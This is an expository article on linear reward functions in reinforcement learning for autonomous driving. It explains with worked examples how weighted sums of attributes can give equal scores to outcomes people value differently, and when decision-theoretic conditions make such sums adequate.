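# Linear reward attributes and the outcomes users care about in reinforcement learning

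## Rewards, attributes and outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers commonly build that reward as a weighted sum of measured quantities such as distance covered, collisions and comfort. With such a sum, a car that always stops halfway to its destination can earn the same reward for progress as a car that completes half its trips and never starts the rest, although passengers would hardly call the two equally good.

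### States, actions and returns

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some state (for a car, its position and speed, the road ahead, the vehicles nearby). The agent takes an action, such as braking or steering. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it by five parts: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward in this model is called a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

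A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probabilities of the actions the agent takes. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the task, such as one drive. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

One policy can produce many trajectories, because traffic and starting points vary and the policy may choose actions at random. The policy's expected return, $J(\pi)=E_\pi[G(\tau)]$, is the average of the returns from these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. Engineers estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the returns, and learning algorithms search for the policy that maximises it. Planning and control engineers reverse the sign and minimise the result, which they call a cost.

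A utility function also scores whole trajectories, but it must give a higher expected score to whichever policy people prefer. The return is a designer's attempt at such a function, and it may not meet this condition.

Many algorithms also discount, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that decides ten times a second. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 22.9 seconds ahead keeps a tenth of its value and one 68.7 seconds ahead keeps a thousandth. The length of the time step matters as much as the discount factor. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* used 0.99 (for one of the eight, this is its first author's guess), but one of them had steps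 of 33 milliseconds and another had steps of two seconds. A reward therefore fell to a tenth of its value after about 7.6 seconds in the first and about 7.6 minutes in the second.

Knox distinguishes a discount factor that is part of the problem from one that is a setting of the algorithm, used to keep learning stable. The first affects which policy is best: a reward of 2 one step later beats a reward of 1 now only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. A drive ends, so its rewards have a finite sum without discounting, and Knox recommends leaving discounting out of the problem for such tasks. Unless a discount is stated, "return" here means the undiscounted sum of rewards.

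### The linear reward

An attribute is a measured quantity that enters a reward function, for example the metres of progress in one step, or a 1 for a collision and a 0 otherwise. A linear reward multiplies each attribute $\phi_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds the products:

$$R(s,a,s')=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

Summing one attribute over a whole trajectory gives its attribute total, $\Phi_i(\tau)$. Since the weights never change, the return is the weighted sum of these totals, and since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the expected return is the weighted sum of the average totals:

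$$G(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,\Phi_i(\tau),\qquad J(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,E_\pi[\Phi_i(\tau)]$$

A policy's score thus depends only on the average total of each attribute. This holds because the reward is linear in the attributes, added over time steps and averaged over trajectories. A designer can change any one of these three properties and keep the others, although they are easy to confuse.

A reward that is linear in its attributes at each step need not be linear in the state, because an attribute can itself be a curved function of the state. In *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the reward is a linear combination of functions that can be powers of quantities such as the distance to the lane centre. If the distance is squared, doubling it quadruples the penalty, but the reward is still linear in the attribute "squared distance". Linearity does rule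 out interaction between attributes, so a metre of progress earns the same whether the ride is smooth or rough. The reward in *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) allows interaction by multiplying progress by factors for speed, lane alignment, time to collision and comfort, among others. It then subtracts penalties for near-critical situations. Most of the factors range from 0.1 to 1, so the worst value on one of them cuts the reward for a metre of progress to a tenth before penalties. The worst value for comfort cuts it to half.

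The return adds up the rewards from every time step of a drive, whether each reward is a weighted sum or a product of attributes. Some quantities are hard to express as a sum over time steps. The hardest jolt of a drive, for example, is a maximum, so adding up the jolt measured at each step does not give it. A designer can work around this by including the hardest jolt so far in the state and penalising each increase in it, since the increases add up to the maximum.

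The expected return averages the scores of all possible drives, weighting each by its probability, whether the score is linear or nonlinear in the attributes. Replacing a weighted sum of attributes with a product changes the score of each drive but not how the scores are averaged.

People often defend scalar rewards with Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis, which *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) quotes. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single received number. This involves adding rewards over time and averaging over chance. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the reward at each step is calculated, so it doesn't support using a weighted sum of attributes.

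### Outcomes and users

An outcome variable is a measurable quantity that describes what the task achieved for the people affected, not how the agent did it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, give the duration of a trip in seconds, its cost in dollars and a passenger's satisfaction as examples. An attribute is anything the designer put into the reward formula, whether or not it measures an outcome.

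A small example from Knox shows the difference. An agent moves about a grid and should reach a goal cell quickly. If it receives −1 for each step until it arrives, the return is the negative of the time taken, and time taken is the outcome that matters. If it instead receives 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, the return counts moves towards the goal, and the agent can increase it without limit by stepping back and forth without ever arriving. Both rewards are linear, with one attribute each. In driving, the distance from the lane centre, the steering angle and the number of lane changes are attributes of the second kind. Designers often include such attributes to guide learning, which is called reward shaping.

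Users here are all the people affected by a vehicle. Besides passengers, they include bystanders (such as pedestrians, cyclists and residents), operators (such as taxi companies), and the regulators responsible for the roads. Knox and colleagues add manufacturers and society at large, and note that the weight each group should get will differ between vehicles and between regions. Some work adapts rewards only to passengers. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a passenger's command selects the reward, but other users, such as cyclists, cannot give commands. A request for comfort adds a penalty on squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes) and lowers the priority of speed, but leaves the traffic-rule terms unchanged.

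### Two published driving rewards

CARLA is an open simulator of urban driving that many research groups use. The paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), contains a reinforcement learning agent trained on this reward:

$$r=-1000\,\Delta d-2\,(\Delta s+\Delta o)+0.05\,\Delta v-0.00002\,\Delta c$$

$\Delta$ is the change since the previous step, $v$ is speed in km/h, $c$ is collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane. The formula rewards a fall in $d$, so $d$ must mean the distance still to go, in kilometres. A weight of 1000 per kilometre is one point per metre.

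Every term in the reward is a change from one step to the next. Over a whole drive the intermediate values cancel, so the undiscounted return depends only on how the drive began and ended. A car that completely mounts the pavement loses 2 points and regains them when it returns to the road, however long it was on the pavement. With discounting, the points regained are worth less than the points lost, so some of the penalty remains. A car still wholly on the pavement at the end has lost the equivalent of two metres of progress.

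The collision term is harder to interpret. A weight means little without the unit and range of its attribute, and the sources seem to conflict on those of $c$. Knox and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, in which case the penalty for the greatest possible damage would cancel the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. But *CARLA* describes the simulator's collision reading as a cumulative impact, and suggests that its agent may have seldom hit pedestrians because of the "large negative reward" for doing so. The penalty could be that large only if $c$ can reach large values.

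The other example comes from Min, Kim and Huh, who published it in 2019 for a car choosing its speed and lane among other traffic. As Knox and colleagues record it, the reward at each step is

$$r=\frac{v-40}{40}+0.5\,[\text{overtakes}]-0.25\,[\text{changes lane}]-10\,[\text{collides}]$$

where $v$ lies between 40 and 80 km/h and each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Pulling out and back in costs 0.5, exactly what overtaking one car earns, so such a manoeuvre pays only through the speed it allows. A collision cancels ten steps at top speed and also ends the run. How long ten steps last is unclear: a step is one frame of the simulator, and the first author did not know how many simulated seconds that was. Overtaking and changing lane are again descriptions of how the car drives.

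Other published rewards are similar. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed add up the terms without weights, and they cite nine more that use hand-tuned weights. Both kinds of reward are linear. In an unweighted sum like Min's, the size of the penalty acts as a weight, so the reviewers' objection that a plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress is true only of the notation. The exceptions in the review include rewards that switch between values according to the situation, and one method that ranks the objectives in strict order. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed control and deviation from the lane centre among the most frequent terms.

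Recent work still defines the reward as a sum of separate terms. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds terms for forward distance, speed and lane offset to a final bonus for finishing the route or a final penalty for crashing or leaving the road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses two rewards. The longer one has up to nine terms, with coefficients ranging from 3 for a collision to 0.05 for discomfort and 0.000025 for each time step. The shorter one has terms only for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) draw most of the coefficients at random and give them to the policy as inputs, so that the simulated roads have varied drivers.

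Papers seldom explain how the numbers in their reward formulas were chosen, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers to ask. All eight teams that described their process had written down a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error until the algorithm learned a policy they found satisfactory. The sample is small, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is widespread in other fields too. If so, a published weight partly reflects what made one algorithm train well in one simulator, and it would be a mistake to read it as a considered judgement of how bad a collision is.

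### Why designers choose a weighted sum

Knox, whose work documents many faulty driving rewards, still advises designers to start with a linear reward and "stubbornly try to make it work". One reason is that people can interpret it. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. It might, for example, treat two metres of progress as worth putting the whole car on the pavement, and anyone who finds that absurd can identify the weight at fault. This advantage is smaller when the attributes have no common measure. Knox and colleagues observe that fines, lost time and passenger discomfort have no obvious conversion between their units, and suggest that this may be partly why designers resort to trial and error.

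Another reason for using linear rewards is that they make the weights easier to compute. Shi and Knox cite Ng and Russell, who argued in a 2000 paper on inferring rewards from observed behaviour that linear rewards are necessary to keep the problem tractable and generally sufficient, because the attributes can capture the nonlinearity. If someone prefers one drive to another, a linear reward turns that preference into a linear inequality in the weights, which standard optimisation methods handle well. Training a policy does not require a linear reward. In the learning rules that Li and colleagues set out, the reward enters each update as a single number, and the update is the same whatever formula produced that number.

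Linearity also allows designers to reuse what an agent has learned when the weights change. Suppose that an agent has learned, for some policy $\pi$, how much of each attribute it can expect to accumulate after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Call these amounts $\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$; the literature knows them as successor features. The expected return from that point on is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

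If the price of fuel doubles, the designer doubles the fuel weight and recomputes the sum without further driving. Knox and colleagues use fuel prices as their example and call the technique promising for driving. They say the same of a companion method, generalised policy improvement, which picks in each state the action that scores highest under any of the policies already learned. The recalculated values are as accurate as the learned amounts, but they apply only to the old policies. If a car has only learned to drive fast, the designer can recalculate the fuel costs of its existing policies, but the car may still need new training to find the best way of driving slowly.

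## How different outcomes come to the same score

A policy's score depends only on the weights and on its average attribute totals, so designers can recalculate the cost of fuel without further driving. But two policies with the same averages receive the same score, even if they produce very different trips and passengers clearly prefer one of them.

### Why only average totals count

Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of a policy's average attribute totals, with one entry for each attribute. The expected return of a linear reward, which is the weighted sum of these averages, is then

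$$J(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,E_\pi[\Phi_i(\tau)]=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

This holds even when the attributes depend on one another. If a car crashes on a tenth of its trips and arrives late on a tenth, its score is the same whether or not the crashes and late arrivals happen on the same trips.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) derives this formula for discounted rewards and calls $\mu(\pi)$ the policy's feature expectations ("feature" means attribute). According to *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), these are the same as the successor features of the fuel example when there is discounting.

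The difference between the scores of two policies is

$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)=w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi_1)-\mu(\pi_2)\big)$$

Two policies can get the same score because gains on some attributes cancel losses on others, in which case some other choice of weights will give them different scores. They also get the same score if their attribute averages are identical, and then they tie under every choice of weights. With two attributes, each policy is a point on a chart, with average progress on one axis and average crashes on the other. All the points with a given score lie on a straight line. Changing the relative weights tilts the line, so policies at different points on it no longer tie, but policies at the same point still do.

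Abbeel and Ng put this to good use. They wanted a program to learn a task such as driving from an expert whose reward nobody has written down. If the program finds a policy $\pi$ whose average totals are close to those of the expert's policy $\pi_E$, its score must be close too:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\le\|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|$$

The bars $\|\cdot\|$ stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. The program needs a limit on the length of $w$ but not the weights themselves. The guarantee requires the expert's reward to be linear in the listed attributes. Abbeel and Ng show that if the reward is slightly nonlinear, the loss is at most proportional to the largest departure from a linear reward in any state. If the departure is large, a policy can match every average and still drive in a way the expert would reject.

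The same paper shows how easily different policies can have the same averages. A program flips a coin at the start of each run to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. With a fair coin, the program's average totals are midway between those of the two policies. A car that always travels at 100 km/h for an hour therefore covers the same average distance as one that travels at 80 km/h on half its one-hour trips and at 120 km/h on the rest. With $k$ attributes, any mixture of policies has the same averages as some mixture of at most $k+1$ of them. If a reward has three attributes, a fleet with a hundred driving styles gets the same score as a fleet that uses only four of those styles in suitable proportions.

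Different outcomes can get the same score in five ways, and each needs a different fix. The halfway car example, which illustrates curvature, comes from Knox and colleagues, and the safe-arrival example develops a remark in their paper. The other main examples, and all the utilities given to outcomes below, are made up.

### Weights

Suppose a reward gives +1 for each kilometre of progress and −10 for a crash. A car that drives 10 km and then crashes scores $10-10=0$. A car that stays parked also scores 0, but almost anyone would prefer that to the crash.

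The two trajectories have different attribute totals. One car drives 10 km and crashes once, while the other stays parked and doesn't crash. They get the same score only because the crash penalty is exactly ten times the reward for a kilometre. The parked car would score higher if the penalty were 11 times that reward, and the crashed car would if it were 9 times. The designer can therefore break the tie by changing the weights, without changing the attributes or the formula.

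A heavier crash penalty lowers the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. Such a rate always exists, because any finite penalty equals the reward for driving some distance. With a penalty of 1,000, it is one crash every 1,000 km on average. A tie is a fault only if people don't consider driving at that crash rate and staying parked equally good. The designer has to choose weights so that policies with equal scores are ones people also regard as equally good.

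### Curvature

The example of the halfway car comes from an exercise in which Knox and colleagues try to define progress toward the destination as an attribute. Their candidate is the share of the route that the car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Stretches of equal length count the same.

They then compare two policies. One always stops exactly halfway along the route, so its progress is 0.5 on every trip. The other completes half of its trips and doesn't start the rest, so its progress is 1 or 0 with equal chance. The averages are equal:

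$$1\times0.5=0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$$

For their own commutes, Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer a service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them off halfway. No weight on progress can express this preference, because with a weight of $w$ both services get an average reward of $0.5w$. Adding fuel, wear and driving time as attributes doesn't help if they are proportional to distance, because both services cover the same average distance and so have the same averages for those attributes.

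Suppose that passengers value a completed trip at 1, no trip at 0, and being left halfway at 0.1. The car that always stops halfway has an expected utility of 0.1, while the car that completes half its trips has an expected utility of $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$. The smallest change that breaks the tie is to score each trip by a curved function of its progress, so that going half the distance is worth less than half as much as completing the trip. The result is an additive utility, even if the other attributes are unchanged.

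A Markov reward can still reproduce this curve. On a 10 km route, a reward of 0.02 for each of the first five kilometres and 0.18 for each of the last five gives exactly the utilities above. This reward depends only on the car's position on the route, which is part of its state. It is also linear in a new attribute that replaces the old one. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) therefore describes the assumption of a linear reward as not restrictive, but the designer still has to find the right function.

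The function may be hard to find even for one attribute. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off point is generally worst when it is far from both the pick-up point and the destination, so 0.1 may be too high. The value also depends on what passengers would do there. Someone travelling to a drug store for urgent medication loses more by being left halfway than someone going for a snack. The car will seldom have information about the purpose of a trip, so they suggest making a coarse estimate from whatever information is available. They avoid the simpler attribute "reached the destination" because it treats all other drop-off points as equal.

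If passengers value being stranded halfway at −0.3, the reward has to subtract 0.06 for each of the first five kilometres and add 0.26 for each of the last five. A car that strands its passengers on more than about 77% of its trips would then score higher by never setting out.

### Interaction

A curved function of each attribute is not enough when the value of one attribute depends on another. Knox and colleagues warn that a linear reward could be wrong if success is a conjunction, such as reaching the destination without a collision. To see why, compare two cars:

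| Result of the trip | Car A | Car B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arrives without a crash | 50% | 0% |
| Arrives after a crash | 0% | 50% |
| Crashes and does not arrive | 50% | 0% |
| Stays at home | 0% | 50% |

Both cars arrive on half their trips and crash on half, but half of car A's trips are safe arrivals and none of car B's are.

An additive utility scores a trip as $f(\text{arrival})+g(\text{crash})$, where each attribute is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Whatever the functions $f$ and $g$, both cars have the expected utility

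$$\tfrac12 f(1)+\tfrac12 f(0)+\tfrac12 g(1)+\tfrac12 g(0)$$

An additive utility depends only on how often each attribute takes each value, and these frequencies are the same for both cars. The cars differ in how often arrivals and crashes occur together, which does not affect the score.

Suppose someone assigns a utility of 1 to a safe arrival, 0.5 to staying at home, 0.1 to an arrival after a crash and 0 to a crash without arrival. Car A then has an expected utility of 0.5 and car B has 0.3, so this person prefers car A. Other people might prefer car B because it never crashes without arriving, which is the worst of the four results. If they value an arrival after a crash at 0.4 and staying at home at 0.8, car B has an expected utility of 0.6 and car A still has 0.5. A third group might be indifferent because they think a crash is equally bad whether or not the car arrives. Only this third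 group's preferences fit an additive utility.

Decision theorists use the same pattern of gambles to check whether utilities add up. For values $x_1,x_1'$ of one attribute and $x_2,x_2'$ of another, they compare an even chance of $(x_1,x_2)$ or $(x_1',x_2')$ with an even chance of $(x_1,x_2')$ or $(x_1',x_2)$. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call the attributes additively independent if a person is indifferent between the two gambles for all such values. They also give a formula with an interaction term for certain preferences that are not additive. For the two cars it becomes

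$$u=k_1a+k_2s+(1-k_1-k_2)\,as$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the car arrives and $s$ is 1 if it does not crash. The constant $k_1$ is the value of arriving after a crash, and $k_2$ is the value of staying at home. The product $as$ is 1 only for a safe arrival. Its coefficient is 0.4 for the people who prefer car A, which means they value arrival and safety more when they get both. The coefficient is −0.2 for those who prefer car B, because for them each partly makes up for the lack of the other. Car A's lead over car B is always half this coefficient.

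The smallest change is therefore to add one attribute, "arrived without a crash", with a positive or negative weight. To compute it, the state must include whether the car has crashed during the trip. Multiplying attributes within each step, as *Beyond Policy Support* does with progress and comfort, would not be enough. The car may crash in the third minute and arrive in the twentieth, so no single step contains both events.

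Many simulated tasks avoid this tie by ending the run at a collision. Knox and colleagues report this rule for eight of the ten driving tasks they describe in detail. A car can't arrive after a crash in such a task, so car B's behaviour is impossible. The tie can appear when someone reuses the reward in a task where a car may drive on after a minor collision.

### Timing

A patient who takes two doses of a drug one hour apart and a patient who takes them twelve hours apart have the same total number of doses. No function of that total, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two patients, even if it also uses other totals that are the same for both.

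Suppose that each dose is 100 mg and that the body clears half of what remains every four hours. A patient who takes the second dose one hour after the first still has about 84 mg in the body, so the amount rises to 184 mg. A patient who waits twelve hours has 12.5 mg left, so the amount rises to 112.5 mg. If more than 150 mg is dangerous, only the first patient is in danger, for a little over an hour.

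The smallest change is to add an attribute that depends on when things happen, such as the time spent above 150 mg. The state must then include the amount of the drug in the body or the time since each dose. With this addition, the reward is still Markov and linear.

Discounting also makes a score depend on timing, but it may break the tie in favour of the more dangerous schedule. If each dose earns one point and the discount factor is 0.99 per hour, the doses one hour apart earn $1+0.99=1.99$, and the doses twelve hours apart earn $1+0.99^{12}\approx1.89$. The dangerous one-hour schedule scores higher because its second point comes sooner. Discounting accounts for when each reward arrives but not for how the doses combine in the body.

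Similarly, ten hard brakes in one minute may make a car passenger sick, while ten spread over two hours may go almost unnoticed. The pavement term in *CARLA* is a published example. It scores the change in the car's overlap with the pavement at each step, so its undiscounted total is the same whether the car returns to the road after a second or a minute. Penalizing the overlap itself at each step would distinguish the two cases.

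A designer also learns nothing about the weights from preferences between trajectories with the same totals. Shi and Knox fit weights by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. Each answer gives a linear inequality whose coefficients are the differences between the two trajectories' totals. If the totals are identical, every coefficient is zero and the inequality rules out no weights. Shi and Knox assume that the chosen attributes capture the entire trajectory. If timing matters and no attribute depends on it, that assumption is false, and fitting the weights more accurately won't fix the problem.

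### Measurement

Two cars cover the same 10 km at the same speeds without a collision. One leaves 1.5 metres when it passes a cyclist and the other leaves 30 centimetres. If the reward's only attributes are progress, time and collisions, the two drives have identical attribute values at every step. Changing the weights, applying curves to the attributes, multiplying them together or adding timing rules would still give both drives the same score, because the inputs are the same.

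A step-by-step log of the attributes distinguishes this case from a timing tie. The two patients' logs have the same totals but show doses at different hours. The two cars' logs are identical, and neither records the cyclists' fright.

Knox and colleagues list missing attributes as a warning sign in a reward. They quote Amodei and colleagues, who wrote in an earlier paper on AI safety that leaving an attribute out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. An attribute that seems to cover an outcome may still record too little of it. Knox and colleagues describe the reward in *LeTS-Drive*, a 2019 driving study. Its smoothness term subtracts 0.1 whenever the car's action includes acceleration, however strong. The other terms penalise each time step and collisions. A gentle trip and a jerky one therefore get the same score if neither has a collision and both take the same time and have the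 same number of steps with acceleration.

The smallest change is to measure something new, which is easy if the information is already in the car's state. A car that tracks cyclists can also record how much room it leaves them, and the designer only has to add that distance to the reward. A passenger's fear is harder to measure. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like, leaving the passenger to wonder whether the driver has noticed the danger. The situation turns out to be safe, so an attribute for collisions doesn't record the fear. Measuring it would take a survey, a sensor or some observation of what passengers do afterwards.

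The car doesn't need access to the new measurement after training. Knox and colleagues describe a reward, designed by Toromanoff and colleagues, that sets a desired speed using information about traffic lights and obstacles that the simulator supplies only during training. Designers could similarly pay test passengers to report discomfort while the car is learning.

### How ties affect training

Some of these ties may look harmless. In the halfway example, a car that always completes its trips has an average progress of 1, which is higher than the average for either tied policy. An algorithm that finds this better policy never has to choose between the tied ones.

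Often, however, the best imaginable policy is unachievable, and the best achievable policies can tie. Suppose a car's battery lasts for 50 km a day, and ten customers a day each request a 10 km trip. If we ignore the empty drives between customers, the car's average progress per request can be at most 0.5. It can reach this maximum by taking all ten customers halfway, or by taking five all the way and refusing the others. Both schedules, and many others, are optimal under the linear reward. With the passengers' utilities from the halfway example, the ten half-trips have a total utility of 1, and the five complete trips have a total utility of 5.

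Training does not break a tie between two policies with the same expected return. If a car chooses between them by flipping a biased coin at the start of each run, Abbeel and Ng's result on mixtures implies that its expected return is the same whatever the bias. The gradient of expected return with respect to the bias is therefore zero. An algorithm that adjusts the bias to increase expected return can't improve it, even if the algorithm runs for longer or is made more accurate.

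Researchers who study learning from demonstrations have long dealt with this ambiguity. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that several policies can have the same expected feature counts, so a method that matches these counts needs additional conditions to choose a policy. Many sets of weights can also lead to policies with the expert's counts. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses between these sets using the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means choosing the explanation that assumes least beyond the data. Designers who write a reward by hand seldom state any such condition, so other influences determine which policy the agent learns.

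Which policy an algorithm learns depends partly on how easy each one is to learn. A car that takes everyone halfway only has to learn the first half of each route, while a car that completes half the trips has to learn whole routes and how to refuse requests. The algorithm will probably find the halfway policy first, and switching to the other would not raise its score. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Knox and colleagues present the halfway car as a thought experiment and did not train policies on it.

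A small extra term can also decide which policy scores higher. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for each request the car accepts, the policy that always stops halfway scores 0.51 and the policy that completes half its trips scores 0.505. If the designer instead subtracts 0.01 for each departure, to cover wear on the motor, the scores are 0.49 and 0.495, so the better policy scores higher. The designer may have given neither term much thought. Any amount above zero is enough to break an exact tie, and published rewards contain far smaller terms than these, such as the 0.000025 for each time step in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*.

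Chance can have the same effect when engineers compare policies by their measured returns. Over 100 test trips, the car that always stops halfway averages exactly 0.5. The car that completes each trip with probability one half averages more than 0.5 in about 46% of such tests, less in about 46%, and exactly 0.5 in about 8%. An engineer who keeps the policy with the higher average is therefore almost as likely to keep the worse one as the better one.

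Exact ties are rare in practice because measured totals seldom agree to the last decimal, but near-ties have much the same effect. If the car that passes cyclists at 30 centimetres saves two seconds by doing so, it scores slightly higher under a reward for progress and time, however much it frightens them.

| Kind of tie | Example | What the two cases share | Least change that breaks the tie | Origin of the example |
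|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 km and then a crash; staying parked | Only the weighted sum | New weights | Illustration |
| Curvature | Always stopping halfway; completing half the trips | The average total of each attribute | A curved function of one attribute total | Knox and colleagues |
| Interaction | Half the trips are safe arrivals; none are | How often each attribute takes each value | An attribute for the combination, such as arriving without a crash | Illustration, from a remark by Knox and colleagues |
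| Timing | Two doses one hour apart; twelve hours apart | Every attribute total | An attribute that depends on timing, with the necessary history in the state | Illustration |
| Measurement | Passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres; at 30 centimetres | Every recorded value at every step | A new measurement | Illustration |

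## When a weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum of attribute totals is enough for people who are indifferent between any two policies with the same sum. Decision theorists have worked out which preferences have this property, and a designer can check for them by asking people to choose between gambles.

### Two conditions on preferences

Let $u(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be a person's utility as a function of the attribute totals. Additive independence means that the person's choice between two gambles depends only on each attribute's own distribution. The two cars with equal crash and arrival rates are an example that tests this condition. For another example, suppose half of a taxi service's trips take 20 minutes and half take 40, while half have no hard brakes and half have six. If duration and hard brakes are additively independent for a passenger, the passenger doesn't care whether the hard brakes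 happen on the slow trips or the fast ones.

Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined this independence through indifference between special pairs of gambles. He proved that it makes the utility a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. For two attributes the argument is short. Choose a reference value for each, $x_1^*$ and $x_2^*$. Then compare an even chance of $(x_1,x_2)$ or $(x_1^*,x_2^*)$ with an even chance of $(x_1,x_2^*)$ or $(x_1^*,x_2)$. Each attribute has the same distribution in both gambles, so the person is indifferent and the expected utilities are equal. If we set $u(x_1^*,x_2^*)=0$ and double both sides, we get

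$$u(x_1,x_2)=u(x_1,x_2^*)+u(x_1^*,x_2)$$

One term on the right depends only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$, so the utility is additive. Fishburn's proof holds even if the utility is not continuous or the attributes are not numbers.

The proof needs every combination of attribute values to be possible. *Decomposition of utility functions on subsets of product sets* proves that the standard theorem for additive and multiplicative utilities needs two more conditions when some combinations are missing. Driving tasks that end at a collision lack one combination, an arrival after a crash. An additive utility can match any values a person gives the three remaining combinations, so in these tasks it makes no difference whether crashes and arrivals interact.

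The functions in an additive utility may be curved, but a linear reward needs them to be straight lines. The extra condition is risk neutrality in each attribute. With everything else fixed, the person must be indifferent between a gamble on an attribute and the average of that gamble for certain. A passenger who is risk-neutral about duration doesn't mind whether a trip takes 30 minutes for certain or has an even chance of taking 20 or 40. A passenger whose train leaves in 35 minutes does mind. Indifference to all such gambles means that

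$$f\!\left(\frac{x+x'}{2}\right)=\frac{f(x)+f(x')}{2}$$

for any two values $x$ and $x'$, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines. Additive independence and risk neutrality together mean that only the average of each attribute matters to the person, and those averages are all that a linear reward takes into account.

A designer does not need to check for risk neutrality when an attribute has only two values, because a straight line can pass through any two points. This applies to whether a car crashed, but not to the number of hard brakes, which can take more than two values.

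A curve may also be nearly straight over the range that matters. Suppose a passenger's annoyance at a delay of $d$ minutes is $d+d^2/100$. If no trip is more than 4 minutes late, the curved part, $d^2/100$, never exceeds 0.16, so a straight line is a good approximation. For a delay of an hour, the straight part is 60 and the curved part is 36. A weight on delay that works well for a shuttle on a private campus could therefore work badly for a city taxi.

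When additive independence fails, a weaker condition may still hold. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's choices between gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, a passenger may prefer a trip that is certain to take 30 minutes to one with an even chance of taking 20 or 40, whether the ride is smooth or rough, but still mind each extra minute more when it is rough. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives general formulas from this condition and shows that the additive utility is a special case. The formula with a product term, which described the preferences between the two cars that crash and arrive equally often, is also a special case.

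*Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that if such a formula gives a utility with no upper or lower bound, either the utility is additive or preferences over some attribute reverse. They reverse because an interaction makes the value of one attribute depend on the level of another, and if that level can go far enough, more of a good attribute makes the outcome worse. Distance, duration and damage are bounded in a single drive, so this result does not give a designer a reason to leave out an interaction.

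### Objectives defined on several averages

Engineers often state a goal as a rule about a policy's averages, such as "keep the crash rate below a limit and otherwise be as quick as possible". In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked when a single reward can express such a rule. They start with $k$ reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_k$, which give each policy $k$ expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_k$. If each reward function is one attribute, these returns are the average attribute totals, but discounted. An objective is any rule that ranks all policies by these $k$ numbers.

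Their Theorem 1 is that if any single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum

$$R(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

with fixed weights. If no weighted sum gives the right ranking, a designer who keeps the same states can stop looking for a cleverer formula.

The proof uses the average discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. The expected return of any Markov reward is a sum of these counts weighted by the rewards, so it is linear in the counts. If the single reward ranks policies only by $J_1,\dots,J_k$, two policies that agree on all of these must have the same return under the single reward. Its return can then change only if at least one $J_i$ changes. Since the $J_i$ are also linear in the counts, the single reward's return must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

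The theorem excludes strict priority orders, such as "safety first, then progress". This order ranks policies with the same crash rate by how much progress they make, so a weighted sum must give progress a positive weight. But then a gain in progress can outweigh a small enough rise in the crash rate, which violates the priority order. A very heavy crash weight reproduces the order for a finite list of policies, because there is a smallest nonzero difference between their crash rates. Skalse and Abate rank all policies, including those that choose actions at random, so the differences can be arbitrarily small.

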